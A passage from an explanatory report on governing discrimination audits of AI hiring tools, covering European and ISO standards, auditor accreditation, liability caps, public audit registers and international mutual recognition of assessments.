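With those rules, the third design is the most workable for now. It lets experts standardise measurement, which they understand, and makes an identifiable party responsible for the value judgement. The scope of prEN 18283 already points towards local declaration, since it relies on the specifications of the provider and the deployer. But those two parties gain the most from a lenient limit, so the final text should involve another party. The same caution applies to companies' descriptions of their systems under the German standard IDW PS 861.

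### Checking the auditors

A common procedure is useful only if auditors can follow it. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks whether a firm is competent to certify others. For AI management systems, accreditation and certification now each have a standard. The accreditation body judges the certification firm against ISO/IEC 42006, and the firm judges the provider against ISO/IEC 42001.

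There is no equivalent chain for discrimination. A firm accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 has shown that it can audit a management system, but it may have nobody who can choose the right comparison pool or recognise that a ratio hides a badly treated subgroup. ISO/IEC 17029, a general standard for bodies that verify claims, may be a better starting point, since "group B's impact ratio was 0.625" is a claim. It would still need added requirements on statistics, equality law and the handling of sensitive data.

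In related European work, CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18285, a framework for assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it among current projects. Another draft, prEN 18274, sets out the knowledge and skills of professional AI ethicists, including an understanding of fundamental rights. A standard for auditors would also need rules on independence and evidence, because auditors judge companies rather than advise them as ethicists usually do.

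In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered three options: certifying or registering professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with the first, which it considered the most promising because the technical standards needed for the others were still immature. It planned a consortium of interested groups to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine. It also promised £11 million for a fund to support new assurance methods.

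This order of work is sensible because an auditor can behave honestly before anyone agrees on a fairness measure. However, the plan is voluntary, and the certification scheme does not appear to have opened. A code of ethics also would not give auditors the right to see a provider's records, and auditors in New York complained about lacking that access.

### Liability and public registers

Lawmakers could make auditors less hesitant by capping their liability. Germany does this for auditors of company accounts, with a cap of €1.5 million for ordinary negligence in the audit of most companies. A cap at that level would not have helped the auditor in the earlier example, who faced a bill of £900,000. The cap would have to be much lower, or the auditor would need insurance. Insurance would shift part of the loss to the insurer, and a low cap would leave part of it with the employers who relied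 on the report.

A fair compromise would protect only auditors who followed a recognised procedure and disclosed its limits, and never those who knew a conclusion was false. It should not protect the audited company from applicants' claims. Colorado's 2024 law shows how protection for auditors and protection for companies can be confused. It offered companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation and also followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. A company could thus gain legal protection partly by following a document that sets no limit on how unequally its tool treats people.

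A public register of audits would make it harder for clients to hide bad results. The EU database will list high-risk systems, including hiring tools, with the provider's declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Those instructions must, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups, so some useful figures may become public. But because the database registers systems rather than audits, a provider that hired an auditor and received an adverse opinion would not have to mention the audit there.

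Medicine has a better model in clinical trials, which researchers register before they begin so that others can notice when results never appear. An auditor could register an engagement before testing, with the tool's version, the measure, the limit and the name of whoever set that limit. The register would later show the conclusion, or that the client had ended the work early. It should keep old entries, because employers in New York erased earlier results by posting new ones at the same address. Each entry also needs a date and a version, or readers may mistake an old result for a current one, as they could with Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check.

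### What countries could recognise from each other

Under *mutual recognition*, countries accept each other's assessments. This could save a provider that sells in several countries a good deal of repeated audit work.

Methods are the easiest part to share, because countries with very different equality laws can agree on how to calculate an impact ratio and its uncertainty. Singapore has adopted TR 24027 as a national reference document, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026), and the European standards bodies adopted TS 12791 in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024).

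Accreditation bodies already accept one another's decisions through international arrangements, so a Japanese firm accredited to audit management systems does not have to prove its competence again in every country. Under a similar arrangement for discrimination audits, auditors would still have to show separately that they know each country's law.

Auditors in different countries can reuse only some of each other's evidence. A British auditor could accept a Japanese colleague's finding that version 4.1 of a hiring tool uses certain inputs, or that the provider tests every release. Selection rates for applicants in Osaka would be of little use, because applicants in Leeds differ and employers there may set another cut-off. Privacy law may also prevent auditors from sharing relevant records across borders, and Article 4a of the AI Act restricts the sharing of sensitive data used to detect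 bias.

An audit verdict reached under one country's law cannot be reused in another. Suppose the Japanese auditor concludes that the tool complies with the Equal Employment Opportunity Act because marking down career gaps is not one of the three listed practices. That may be correct in Japan, but in Britain the same rule could be indirect discrimination against women, and the employer would have to justify it.

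Trade agreements on product testing already deal with this difficulty. Under many of them, an assessor in one country can certify a product for sale in another, but must apply the rules of the country where the buyer will use it. The AI Act provides for such agreements with countries outside the EU. Under such an agreement, a firm in Tokyo could audit the hiring tool for a German employer with its usual methods and staff, as long as it based its conclusion on German law and German applications.
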